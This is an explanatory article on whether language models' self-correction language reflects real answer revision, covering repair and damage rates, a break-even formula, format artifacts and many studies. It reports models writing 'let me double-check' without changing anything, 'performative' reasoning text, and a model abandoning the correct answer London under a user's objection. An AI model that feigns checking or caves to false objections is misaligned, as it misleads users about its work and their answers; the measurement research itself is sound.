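# Performed self-correction and real answer revision in language models

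## What separates talk of self-correction from a corrected answer?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and each choice depends on the text so far. It cannot delete what it has written, so if an early step in a solution is wrong, the model can only correct it later in the text. Many models introduce such corrections with phrases like "wait", "let me double-check" or "I apologize for the mistake". When a model improves its own answers, researchers call it self-correction, and they disagree about how often it works. The phrases do not resolve this disagreement, because a model can write them without correcting anything.

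A made-up problem shows how talk of self-correction and a corrected answer can each occur without the other. Cinema tickets cost 12 dollars and children pay half price, so a group of two adults and three children pays 42 dollars. Suppose a model first answers 60, having charged everyone full price, and then gets a second attempt. It might write any of the following.

| Second reply | Announces reconsideration? | Repairs the answer? |
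|---|---|---|
| "Wait, children pay half. That makes 24 + 18, so 42." | Yes | Yes |
| "Let me double-check. Five tickets at 12 each is 60, so 60 is right." | Yes | No |
| "The adults pay 24 and the children pay 18, so the total is 42." | No | Yes |
| "Five tickets at 12 each come to 60." | No | No |

A *revision marker* is a word or phrase that signals reconsideration, such as "wait", "actually" or "let me check". *Functional revision* is a change from a wrong answer to a right one, with or without a marker, so both replies that reach 42 count. *Performed self-correction* is text that signals checking or reconsidering without improving the answer, as in the reply that double-checks and gives 60 again.

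*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) prints several examples from GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, working on school word problems. After each answer, the researchers told the model to review it for problems and then improve it. In one problem, a host invites 16 friends and needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, since a quarter of them won't come, at 2 dollars a bag. The model subtracted the missing quarter twice and answered 18 dollars. On review it reported a mistake and changed the answer to 24 dollars, which is correct, but it wrongly blamed the figure of 0.75 bags per invited guest, which comes from the problem. Another problem asks for the cost of 30 days of yogurt at two a day and four for 5 dollars. The model correctly answered 75 dollars, then apologized and cut the total to 37.50. In a third problem, it reviewed a correct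 total of 260 sheep, apologized for a mistake it had not made, repeated the same calculations and got 260 again.

All three replies admit an error, but only the gift-bag reply improves the answer. The sheep reply counts as "performed" because its answer got no better. The check may still have had value, since a person who checks a correct sum and leaves it alone has done something sensible. But any such value needs its own evidence.

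### What a count of phrases can show

Markers of self-correction, such as apologies, are easy to count because people recognise them reliably. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) had two annotators label the same 100 chatbot replies to users who disagreed. The annotators' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.91 for whether a reply contained an apology but only 0.54 for whether the original claim was kept, modified, abandoned or replaced. Arithmetic mostly avoids this difficulty because the new answer can be checked against an answer key.

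Counting phrases can give a rough measure of how often a model talks about correcting itself. *Self-Distillation Zero* (2026), which describes a training method, tracks a list of phrases including "hold on", "my mistake" and "let me start over", and presents the list as a simple, incomplete proxy for overt self-revision. *Reflective Recovery* (2026) uses similar counts to test whether its training method made a model better at recovering from errors or only made it memorise templates. On problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the trained model wrote "I was wrong" 88 times against 60 for a baseline, and "reconsider" 66 times against 29. The researchers read this as a sign that the model monitors its reasoning and recovers from errors. But a model that had memorised templates would write those phrases too, so the counts cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Counts can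 also rise because a model makes more mistakes and so has more to admit.

### "Performed" does not mean "insincere"

"Performed" describes a model's text and its effect on the answer. It does not imply that the model has a motive, such as a wish to deceive.

In rhetoric, the outward form of self-correction is called epanorthosis. A speaker goes back over something just said in order to correct it, as in "thousands, no, millions". Boggia (2026), in *Artificial Epanorthosis*, uses the French rhetorician Pierre Fontanier's 1827 definition, in which the speaker returns to a statement to strengthen, soften or retract it. Only some of these returns correct an error. Fontanier classed epanorthosis as a figure of thought and not of style, and Boggia concludes that one can study it without knowing what the speaker intended, which is useful when the speaker is a language model.

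Roman orators had a motive for feigning self-correction. In *Institutio Oratoria* (1920 translation), Quintilian recommends pretending to regret something just said, as Cicero did when he asked a court why he had brought in "so respectable a character". Such touches make a speech seem simple and spontaneous, so the judges accept its statements with less suspicion. Quintilian also distinguishes correction, which amends what was said, from hesitation, which only expresses doubt. By that standard, a model's "hmm, wait" is only hesitation unless the model then changes something.

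The comparison with oratory has a limit that favours the models. Once a model has written "wait, let me reconsider", its next words depend partly on that phrase. Boggia points out that the phrase can therefore make other lines of reasoning more probable, even if nothing inside the model corresponds to a change of mind. So such a phrase could help to correct an error. Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, set a suitable standard for testing this. They require only that the output reliably shows corrective change, not that the model has human-like internal processes.

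### Four transitions, and what one of them hides

Comparing a first answer with a later one gives four possible transitions. A change from wrong to right is functional revision, and the *repair rate* is the share of initially wrong answers that become right. A change from right to wrong is damage, as in the yogurt example, and the *damage rate* is the share of initially right answers that become wrong. In the sheep example, the answer stays right. The fourth transition, wrong to wrong, includes two different events. On the cinema problem, a model may keep its wrong answer of 60 dollars or replace it with another wrong answer, such as 48.

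Researchers classify the outcomes of self-correction differently. Huang and colleagues gave a separate category to wrong answers that changed but stayed wrong, and put all unchanged answers, right or wrong, under "no change". *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) separates right answers from wrong ones throughout and splits wrong-to-wrong cases by whether the answer changed, so its five types preserve more information.

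In open-ended tasks, a model's second attempt can be entirely new and still contain the old fault. Weatherhead and colleagues asked eight models to invent trick questions of the kind psychologists use to test reflection, without copying published ones. The models then explained why their failed questions had failed and tried again. Of the new attempts that also failed, 85% had the same category of fault as before, a result the researchers describe as "fluent self-critique without correction". Because a few kinds of fault dominate, random draws from the observed mix would have matched about 75% of the time, but the difference is still well beyond chance.

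### Three places to look

Revision is easiest to see in a *prompted second attempt*. The model answers, is told to review its work, and answers again, as in the gift-bag problem. The experimenter can then compare two complete answers.

Talk of self-correction can also occur in a reply to a user's objection. Alnasser and colleagues give an example in which a model correctly names London as the capital of the UK, the user calls that completely false, and the model apologizes and switches to Edinburgh. Here the model both apologizes and changes its answer, but a model can also apologize and stick to London, or switch without apologizing. The researchers therefore label what happens to the claim separately from the reply's social manner.

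The remaining place to look for self-correction is inside a *reasoning trace*, the text a model writes while working towards its final answer. A trace may state several *candidate answers* along the way. Kang and colleagues used a second language model to locate them and treated the text between one candidate and the next as a reflection. A reflection is *confirmatory* if the candidate stays the same and *corrective* if a right candidate replaces a wrong one. This method makes it possible to count reflections in long traces, but it misses corrections a model makes to intermediate steps before stating any answer.

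Some terms in research on reasoning traces are easy to confuse with "performed". Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, call reasoning "performative" when measurements of a model's internal activity indicate that it is already strongly confident of its final answer, while its text still reads like deliberation. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, call a step "decorative" when it has little causal influence on the final answer, and found that self-verification steps can be decorative. Neither label depends on whether the answer improved. A check could strongly influence the outcome by making the model keep a right answer, which would make the check confirmatory but not decorative.

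*Drop the Act* (2026) distinguishes a real correction from the performative text that follows it. In one example, a model working on a problem about a dragon first answers 1,200, then subtracts the dragon's reach and corrects itself to 200. Only the restatement after that correction counts as performative. Boppana and colleagues also give a reason not to assume that the language of self-correction is empty. They found backtracking and reconsideration almost exclusively in responses where the model's internal confidence shifted a lot, although the evidence was inconsistent on whether the words and the shifts came at the same moment.

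### Whose information makes the correction?

A model that fixes its program after seeing an error message has done something useful, but it learned from the message that something was wrong. In *intrinsic self-correction*, the model revises its own answer without any new information. In their survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) specify that the same model must make both attempts with the same information. They contrast this with correction that uses code interpreters, web search, human feedback or the correct answers.

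The last of these, *oracle feedback*, can mislead badly. Huang and colleagues pointed out that researchers in some early experiments used the answer key to decide when the model should stop revising. The model therefore never had a chance to change a right answer to a wrong one, and even blind guessing on the remaining questions could raise the score but not lower it.

The wording of a request can also give the model new information. Huang and colleagues describe a writing task in which the model had to use every word on a list. The original instructions did not make this clear, but the later request for feedback included a question about which words were missing, so some of the apparent self-correction came from better instructions. Their own request to "find problems with your answer" presupposes that there are problems, which may be why the model apologized for a correct count of sheep.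 They also tried wordings that allowed for the answer being correct. A user's objection gives the model a claim that the answer is wrong, whether or not that claim is true, so revising in response to it is not intrinsic self-correction.

"Revision" may not be the right word when a model receives no new information. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) explains that in formal theories of belief revision, revising starts from information that conflicts with what the agent already believes. Asking a model to try again supplies no such information, and in the paper's experiments the second attempt behaved like a fresh generation. Some wrong answers will become right by luck on any fresh attempt, so a functional revision shows only that the answer improved. A further comparison is needed to show that reviewing the first answer caused the improvement.

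### How training could teach the words without the skill

Developers train a reasoning model in stages. In *pretraining*, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, which produces a base model. People often correct themselves in writing, so this text contains many examples of "wait" and "actually". *Mid-training* continues next-token prediction on a smaller, selected mixture of text, often rich in mathematics, code and worked solutions.

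*Fine-tuning on traces* trains a model to imitate written reasoning, usually from a stronger model. Several of the systems that Kang and colleagues studied are smaller models trained this way on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. In *reinforcement learning on correct answers*, the model writes many attempts at a problem, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Some developers apply this directly to a base model, which is called *zero-RL*. The best-known reports of an "aha moment", in which a model seems to catch its own error mid-solution, concern models trained this way.

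Models seem most likely to learn the language of self-correction without the skill when they are trained by imitation. Fine-tuning scores the student on how well it predicts each token of the teacher's text. "Wait" is common and tends to appear in recognisable places, such as just after a result, so the student can predict it with little grasp of the problem. To write the correction that should follow, the student has to find the step that failed. A strong teacher is also often right already, in which case its traces show "wait" followed by the same answer, and a student that copies them learns to write "wait" and keep its answer.

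Reinforcement learning does not necessarily eliminate performed self-correction. The reward depends on the final answer, so a model can increase its reward either by correcting errors or by getting the first answer right. In the second case, any self-correction phrases it has learned can remain in the text without contributing to the answer.

This is a hypothesis, and there is a decent case against it. Some of the teacher's traces contain real repairs, and a student model needs some understanding of what went wrong to predict the text of a repair well. Repair rates offer a way to test this. Training on traces should produce more self-correction phrases either way, but the trained model should fix a larger share of its initially wrong answers only if the skill carries over too.

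## How can revision be scored without counting reflective phrases?

A researcher can score functional revision by checking a model's first and second answers against an answer key. The wording of the reply doesn't affect the score.

Call the share of first answers that are right *a*, the repair rate *r* and the damage rate *d*. Wrong answers make up a share 1 − *a* of the problems, so repairing a fraction *r* of them adds (1 − *a*) × *r* to accuracy. Damage takes away *a* × *d*. The net change is therefore:

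> net change = (1 − *a*) × *r* − *a* × *d*

Revision raises accuracy only if the gain is larger than the loss:

> (1 − *a*) × *r* > *a* × *d*

Revision raises accuracy only when the repair rate exceeds the damage rate multiplied by *a* / (1 − *a*). Reitich (2026) derives this break-even condition in *Correction and Corruption* and notes that it is an accounting identity. It holds exactly for any set of problems with both the original and revised answers recorded.

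Suppose a model answers 100 problems and gets 60 right. It then reviews every answer, and all 100 replies contain "let me reconsider". It corrects 8 of the 40 wrong answers (a repair rate of 20%) and spoils 9 of the 60 right ones (a damage rate of 15%), so accuracy falls from 60% to 59%. A phrase count would show the model reconsidering every time. Accuracy falls even though the repair rate is higher than the damage rate, because the model started with more right answers than wrong ones. At that damage rate, it needed a repair rate of 22.5% to break even.

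The same two rates give very different results on easier or harder tests:

| Right at first, of 100 | Repaired | Damaged | Net change | Repair rate needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 14 | 4.5 | +9.5 points | 6.4% |
| 60 | 8 | 9 | −1 point | 22.5% |
| 90 | 2 | 13.5 | −11.5 points | 135% (impossible) |

At 90% initial accuracy, the multiplier *a* / (1 − *a*) is 9, so a model that repairs a fifth of its errors loses accuracy if it damages more than about 2% of its right answers. Even a model that repaired every error would lose accuracy if it damaged more than one right answer in nine. At 95%, the multiplier is 19. For any pair of rates, revision raises accuracy only if initial accuracy is below *r* / (*r* + *d*), which is 57% in the example.

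Reitich measured a real case of this kind. Llama 3.2, a small open model, answered 500 arithmetic problems, then answered them again when shown worked solutions from another model, Mistral. It repaired 32 of its 81 wrong answers (40%) and damaged 114 of its 419 right ones (27%), so accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. This was not intrinsic self-correction, since the worked solutions came from another model, but the change in accuracy is calculated the same way.

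The table above assumes that both rates stay fixed as the problems get harder, but they may not. In a related experiment, Reitich used rates averaged over five levels of difficulty to predict accuracy at a single level, and was off by 7.1 percentage points on average. Using rates measured separately for each level cut the error to 3.8 points. A repair rate therefore depends on the model, the prompt and the set of problems, and may not carry over to another test.

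### What before-and-after totals hide

Papers often report only accuracy before and after revision, which is not enough to recover the repair and damage rates. For example, Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 200 problems from GSM8K, a standard set of school word problems. The model had 191 right at first and 183 after one round of intrinsic self-correction. Reitich calculated from these totals that the model repaired between none and all nine of its wrong answers and damaged between 8 and 17 right ones, so the repair rate could have been anything from 0% to 100%. With oracle feedback, which ruled out damage, the score rose to 195, so the model must have made exactly four repairs.

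Reporting the number of changes as well as the net change helps distinguish models that revise very differently. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), which concerns revised prompts and not revised answers, uses "churn" for the number of problems whose result changes in either direction. In the 100-problem example, the net change is −1 and the churn is 17. A model that made one correct answer wrong and left the rest alone would have the same net change but a churn of 1.

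Churn also affects how easily chance could produce a net change. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a model's review of its own work raised accuracy on 100 problems from 52% to 58%. McNemar's test ignores problems whose result stayed the same and gives the probability of a split between repairs and damage at least as uneven as the one observed, if the two were equally likely. That probability was 0.146, or about one in seven, which corresponds to 9 repairs and 3 damaged answers, so the six-point gain is weak evidence that the review helped. With a reviewer from a different model family, the gain was 12 points and the probability 0.0005, which fits 12 repairs and no damage. By the same test, the 8 repairs and 9 damaged answers in the invented example are indistinguishable from no effect.

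### Percentages of different things

Nine damaged answers are 15% of the 60 right answers but 9% of the 100 problems. Researchers report both kinds of percentage, sometimes under similar names.

In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) give transitions between right and wrong answers as shares of all problems. On logic puzzles that ask for true-or-false values satisfying a formula, they report that revision changed answers from right to wrong on at most 2.1% of all puzzles. That maximum came from Mistral Large, which had only 34.6% of the puzzles right at first, so it damaged about 6% of its right answers. The choice of denominator matters even more for repairs by strong models. On a set of hard multiple-choice reasoning questions, Google's Gemini Pro moved 4% of all problems from wrong to right and 2.9% from right to wrong. Because it started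 at 84% accuracy, it repaired a quarter of its errors and damaged 3.5% of its right answers. It needed to repair about 18% of its errors to break even, and its net gain was 1.07 percentage points.

Papers also use different names for the two rates. Zhang's *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026), a study of 29 models, calls the repair rate "recovery" and the damage rate "harm". One of its charts instead plots repairs and damage as shares of all problems. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) calls the repair rate the "critique score". It uses "confidence level" for the share of right answers that stay right, which is one minus the damage rate.

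The break-even formula uses the two conditional rates to find the initial accuracy above which a method stops helping. In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet used Chain-of-Verification, a method in which the model writes and answers questions that check its draft. Across three difficult tests, it corrected 40.8% of its wrong answers and changed 7.5% of its right answers to wrong ones. If those rates held elsewhere, the method would lower accuracy on any test where the model got more than about 84% right before revision.

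Relative gains can also mislead. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* expresses each change as a percentage of the first score. Groups of human volunteers, answering by majority vote, improved from 44.8% to 58.0% on questions about the order of events. The paper reports this as a gain of 29.5%, though the increase was 13.2 percentage points.

### Would a fresh attempt have done as well?

Net change already includes one control because it compares revision with keeping every first answer, which takes no extra computation and never makes a correct answer wrong. When a system revises only selected answers, Zhang also compares it with revising every answer, because otherwise gains from revision alone might be attributed to the selection.

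Neither comparison rules out lucky repairs. If a model solves a certain type of problem 30% of the time, a fresh attempt will repair about 30% of its wrong answers on that type. To credit the review for repairs, a researcher has to compare it with fresh attempts that use the same amount of computing.

Huang and colleagues compared multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model criticise each other's answers, with self-consistency, which takes the most common of several independent answers. On GSM8K, with nine responses per problem, debate raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5 from 76.7% to 83.0%, while self-consistency reached 88.2%.

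A comparison between revision and resampling can easily match the number of votes but not the amount of computation. In *Refining Over Resampling*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) had models write eight solutions to each problem, put each solution through four rounds of rewriting, self-critique and correction, and take a majority vote. On a set of competition mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, scored 58.0% with this method and 29.4% with a plain vote over eight solutions. Both methods count eight votes, but as described, the refined version needs 104 generations per problem and the plain vote needs 8. The researchers report computation separately and argue that further samples mostly repeat the same few lines of reasoning. A gap this large might well remain if both methods used the same amount of computation, but the eight-vote comparison doesn't test that.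 When they removed the critique but kept the rewriting, accuracy was still 55.6%, so the written self-criticism added only 2.4 points.

*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) separated these factors more carefully by adding a placebo. Three versions of a coding model, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, wrote short Python programs for 378 tasks. When a program failed its tests, the model got up to eight retries. What it saw on each retry depended on the condition, and the table gives the share of tasks solved by the end.

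| What the model saw on each retry | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task only | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Its failed program and a notice that it was wrong (placebo) | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| Its failed program and the test output | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| The same, with an instruction to diagnose the fault in writing first | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

The smallest model solved 56.6% of the tasks in a single attempt. When it retried with the test output, its score was 12.2 points higher than that, but 6.1 points lower than with fresh attempts.

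Verma attributes the loss to anchoring, meaning that a model which sees its failed program tends to reproduce it. Between 33% and 68% of retries that showed the failed program were nearly identical to it, against 2% to 14% of fresh attempts. The loss shrank as the quality of first attempts rose, and at 7 billion parameters the differences were no longer statistically significant. Asking for a written diagnosis reduced the copying somewhat, and at the two larger sizes it gave the best result of the three conditions that showed the failed program, so the verbal reflection apparently helped. But with the largest model it beat fresh attempts by only 0.8 points, which could easily be chance, and it used 2.5 times as many tokens.

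This experiment measures only repair, because the models retried only programs that had failed and so could not break one that worked. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) also provides contrary evidence. On a similar set of programming tasks, four models that saw their error messages did about as well as fresh attempts or better, with 11% to 54% fewer tokens. The paper suggests that more capable models make better use of the messages, which is compatible with Verma's shrinking penalty. However, its comparison is less controlled than Verma's, because the repair attempts always took the most probable next token, while the fresh attempts involved random choices. Repair could also take fewer than five attempts, while the alternative used five samples, which may explain part of the token saving.

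*Reflection or Re-Generation?* makes the nearest equivalent comparison for intrinsic self-correction, where no failed test starts the revision. Five models answered four-option mathematics questions in ten repeated runs. For four of them, revising gave no significant improvement over generating a new answer, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly worse when revising. These results leave little accuracy gain to attribute to the review, although a non-significant difference does not prove that the two processes are the same.

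### Repairs that only make an answer readable

All of these scores depend on reading the model's answers correctly. Usually a program does this by searching for an agreed marker, such as "Final answer:", and it scores the reply as wrong if it finds nothing usable. Suppose a model's first reply reaches the right result but hits the length limit before stating it, and the second reply states it. The program will record a correction even though the result was the same both times.

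Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, split the net change to expose such cases:

> net change = content change + format gain − format loss

The *content change* is repairs minus damage, counting only problems where the program could read both answers. The *format gain* counts problems where the first answer was unreadable and the second was right. The *format loss* counts problems where the first answer was right and the second was unreadable. With each part taken as a share of all problems, the content change plus the format gain minus the format loss equals the total change in accuracy.

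In the 100-problem example, suppose that five of the eight repairs began as unreadable answers and that two of the nine damaged answers became unreadable. The content change is then 3 − 7, or −4 points. The format gain of 5 points and format loss of 2 bring the total to −1, so most of the content loss doesn't show in the total.

Chen and colleagues applied the split to 29 combinations of model and task, which they call cells. The models were four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, from 0.8 to 9 billion parameters, and Google's Gemma-4 with 12 billion. After each answer, the researchers told the model to review its reasoning, fix any errors and otherwise keep the answer. These four cells show the range of results, in percentage points:

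| Model and task | Net change | Content change | Format gain | Format loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) | +14.5 | +0.7 | 13.8 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, competition mathematics (MATH) | +10.3 | 0 | 10.2 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) | +8.0 | −2.3 | 10.7 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, trivia questions (TriviaQA) | +3.3 | +3.0 | 0.3 | 0 |

Rounding accounts for the small mismatches. On the exam questions, the 2-billion-parameter model appeared to gain eight points from self-correction, but its readable answers got worse. In the 12 cells where at least 5% of first answers were unreadable, the format effect was larger than the content effect by a median of 5.5 points. The trivia result is an exception, since nearly all of that gain came from changed answers.

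The split alone cannot prove that format caused the gains, because a model might change its mind in the same reply that fixes its formatting. Chen and colleagues ran a forced-readable test on 14 of the cells. They kept the text the model had already written, added a line such as "Final answer (a single letter):" and allowed the model to continue only with a valid option letter or, for arithmetic, a number. This made every first and second answer readable. If unreadable answers had inflated the original net change, the new figure should move towards the content change.

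Where at least 8% of first answers had been unreadable, the test closed most of the gap between the net change and the content change, with a median of 71%. The paper's text reports eight such cells, but its table contains six, and 71% is the median of those six. The 14.5-point gain on exam questions shrank to 5.3 points, still well above the content change of 0.7 points. The 4-billion-parameter model also kept a gain of 4.8 points on the same questions. Chen and colleagues offer two explanations for the remaining gains and do not choose between them. Some real revisions may be among the unreadable answers, which the content change excludes, or the added line may itself prompt a little new problem-solving.

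Prompt wording can turn an apparent loss into an apparent gain. Chen and colleagues' original prompts asked for the answer in a bracketed placeholder, which models sometimes copied literally, and invited a full new solution during review, which often ran past the length limit. A repaired version used worked examples, asked for a short review and allowed more space. They compared both versions in eight cells, and the sign of the net change reversed in four. Qwen3.5-4B went from losing 6.8 points on GSM8K to gaining 1.0, and nearly all of that difference was due to format.

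Format does not explain all four reversals, though. On science questions, the smallest model went from +0.7 to −4.0 points, and after subtracting the format effects, the content change still went from +4.4 to −4.7. The earlier answer-reading program also misread letters in multiple-choice replies, so that row is hard to trust. A cleaner comparison varied only the wording of the review request. On exam questions, asking Qwen3.5-4B to work through every option again changed the format effect from +10.5 points to −1.0, while the content change stayed at zero.

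The result has other limits. The content change covers only problems with two readable answers. Because the second answer comes from the revision, revision affects which problems are included, and repair rates among these problems may differ from those in the full set. After seeing early results, Chen and colleagues also added their rule for excluding cells with too many unreadable answers.

Most of the models are also small. The researchers tested two much larger ones, Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B, on up to 200 problems per task. In all five cells the content change was exactly zero, while the net gains ran from 8.0 to 27.5 points. But between 22% and 49% of the first answers were unreadable. In the cell with the largest gain, only about half of the problems had two readable answers, so the zero content change there is weak evidence about the rest. The replies were also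 long enough that the length limit should be raised before anyone draws conclusions about self-correction.

Formatting can also create false effects outside revision. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) describes a test of whether a misleading hint lowers accuracy. All 800 replies were right, but the scoring program marked only 154 of the 400 replies without the hint as correct, and none of the 400 with it. The program had treated a citation marker after the answer as part of the answer, and the models wrote that marker more often when they saw the hint.

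An inaccurate grader distorts a revision score less if it makes the same mistakes on the first and second answers. When Chen and colleagues re-marked the competition mathematics with algebra software, the marks for 92 of the 326 readable pairs for Qwen3.5-4B switched from wrong to right, but the content change stayed the same. A difference in readability between the first and second answers does distort the score. *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail* (2026) proposes exposing such differences by recording whether each reply finished, whether it stated an answer and whether the program could read it, separately from whether the answer was right.

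### What edit distance and phrase counts can add

Edit distance is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. It can show when a model announces a new approach but repeats its old answer, as in many of Verma's anchored retries. It can also show when a model has stopped revising altogether, which is how the paper on SCoRe, a method for training self-correction, uses it.

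Edit distance does not distinguish good changes from bad or pointless ones. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3.5-4B edited 26% of its programs on one coding test, but the number that passed stayed the same and almost none switched between passing and failing. Stav and colleagues report a more extreme case from Codenames, a game in which one player gives a one-word clue to several target words. On review, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced about 99% of its clues, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. Edit distance can also understate a useful change. Replacing a single "<" with "<=" can repair a program but would barely change an edit-distance score.

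Counting phrases can also miss real improvement in revision, as *Self-Distillation Zero* shows. After each wrong first answer, the researchers inserted a sentence saying that the response was not correct and that the model would start over, and the model continued from there. A round of revision raised accuracy on competition problems by 1.1 points before training and by 5.0 points after the first phase of training. The inserted sentence was identical before and after training, so counting such markers would not have detected the improvement. *Self-Distillation Zero* used oracle feedback to decide which answers got that sentence, so the gains are not intrinsic self-correction.

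Researchers can make phrase counts more useful by comparing repair and damage rates between replies with and without revision markers. But models may write "wait" more often on harder problems, which would make the phrase look useless or harmful when the difficulty caused the worse results. An automated judge that labels whole passages as reflective avoids the need for a fixed list of phrases but makes its own errors. In one case, such a judge's labels reversed a trend that human labels had shown. To test whether the words themselves matter, researchers have to add or remove them while keeping the problem and the earlier reasoning fixed.

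## Do models get more answers right when told to check their own work?

Sometimes they do, but about as often they get fewer right. Zhang gave 29 open-weight models (which anyone can download) one round of intrinsic self-correction on up to three tasks each. Accuracy rose in 38 of the 82 combinations of model and task, fell in 39 and stayed the same in 5. The change was less than one percentage point in 45 combinations, but the largest gain was 28 points and the largest loss was 61.

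### The dispute of 2023

Two methods published in 2023 made self-correction popular. In Self-Refine, by Madaan and colleagues, a model writes feedback on its own draft and then rewrites the draft, often several times. In Reflexion, by Shinn and colleagues, a model that has failed a task writes a reflection on the failure and gets it as input on the next attempt. Both teams reported gains.

The early tests of Reflexion and a similar method, RCI, relied on oracle feedback. Huang and colleagues ran the same kind of revision with and without the answer key. They used GSM8K and CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

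| Model and test | First answer | With the answer key | One round without it | Two rounds without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |

Accuracy fell in every case where it had previously risen. The earlier gains on CommonSenseQA were unimpressive anyway, because its questions have only five options. Suppose a program replaced each wrong answer with a random untried option, for up to two rounds, and stopped when the answer key confirmed a correct answer. It would fix half of the errors on average, which would raise GPT-3.5 to 87.9% and GPT-4 to 91.0%. With self-correction, GPT-3.5 scored slightly higher than that and GPT-4 scored lower.

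GPT-3.5's sharp drop on CommonSenseQA may be partly due to the request to "find problems" with its answer. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options often look relevant, so a model asked to find a problem switches to one of them. But Llama 2, an open model from Meta, also did worse after a neutral request, which told it that its answer could be either correct or incorrect. Its accuracy fell from 64.0% to 37.5% on CommonSenseQA and from 62.0% to 43.5% on GSM8K. GPT-4-Turbo lost much less. With the mildest of three wordings, its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 91.5% to 91.0%, a difference of one question in 200.

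Self-Refine had a different flaw. One of its tasks was to use every word on a list, but the first prompt didn't make this clear. When Huang and colleagues reran the original prompts, revision raised coverage of the words from 53.0% to 61.1%. When they instead told the model at the start to use all of the words, its first attempts covered 81.8%, and revision lowered that to 75.1%.

Kamoi and colleagues turned this criticism into a general standard. A test of self-correction should start from the "best-possible initial responses", so the first attempt should get instructions and information as good as the second. By that standard, they found no convincing success for intrinsic self-correction in general tasks through prompting alone. They made an exception for tasks where checking is much easier than answering, such as listing politicians born in New York, where a model can check each name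 separately. They also judged that self-correction works with reliable outside feedback, such as the output of a code interpreter, or after large-scale fine-tuning.

They count a short version of the word-list task as easy to check, so the drop from 81.8% to 75.1% suggests that an easy check doesn't guarantee a gain.

### Twenty-nine models in 2026

Zhang's three tasks were grade-school math problems (GSM8K), yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ), and questions about whether a set of correlations supports a causal claim (Corr2Cause). Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause.

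The largest gain on GSM8K came from Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model. It got 230 of 1,319 problems right at first and 567 after revision, a rise of 25.5 percentage points. It corrected 381 wrong answers but changed 44 right answers to wrong ones, or 19.1% of those it had right at first.

Its first score, 17.4%, is suspiciously low. The older Llama 2 scored 62.0% in the 2023 tests, though in a larger size. Other capable models in Zhang's study also started low, with Llama-3.1-70B at 35.5% and Qwen2.5-72B at 40.9%. The way the study elicited first answers probably lowered these scores.

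The paper doesn't include the first prompt, so the cause is hard to establish. It describes one run in detail, for OLMo-3-7B. That run capped replies at 256 tokens, which could cut off a solution, and omitted the chat format normally used with such models. Only 18 of OLMo's first answers were unreadable, too few to explain its score of 40.4%. The paper gives no such count for Llama-3.1-8B, whose gain could still be largely due to format.

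The second attempt may also have allowed more working. The printed instruction for arithmetic suggests otherwise, since it allows only KEEP or CHANGE with an answer, but a model may ignore it and solve the problem again. Until someone reruns the test with a first prompt that asks for full working, the 25.5 points are poor evidence that Llama can check itself.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a model trained on reasoning traces, is a better case for self-correction. Its accuracy on GSM8K started at 79.5% and rose by 6.5 points (95% interval 4.6 to 8.4). It corrected 48.1% of its wrong answers and changed 4.2% of its right answers to wrong ones. More room to reason could have helped here too, because a second attempt comes with a new token allowance. In a run with a similar model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, about half of the first traces hit a limit of 1,024 tokens, but the second attempt brought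 no net gain, with 27 answers corrected and 31 made wrong.

The extreme results on the other tasks need similar care. On Corr2Cause, three models got exactly 84.77% of their first answers right, which suggests that each gave the same answer to every question. No model scored above 85.3% before or after revision. Qwen3-Coder's rise from 56.1% to 83.7%, the largest gain in the study, might therefore mean only that it switched to the more common answer. The largest loss was on BoolQ, where Devstral, a coding model, fell from 91.4% to 30.5%. Random guessing would get about 50% on yes-or-no questions, so many of Devstral's second answers were probably unreadable or systematically reversed.

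### Gains on tasks that are easy to check

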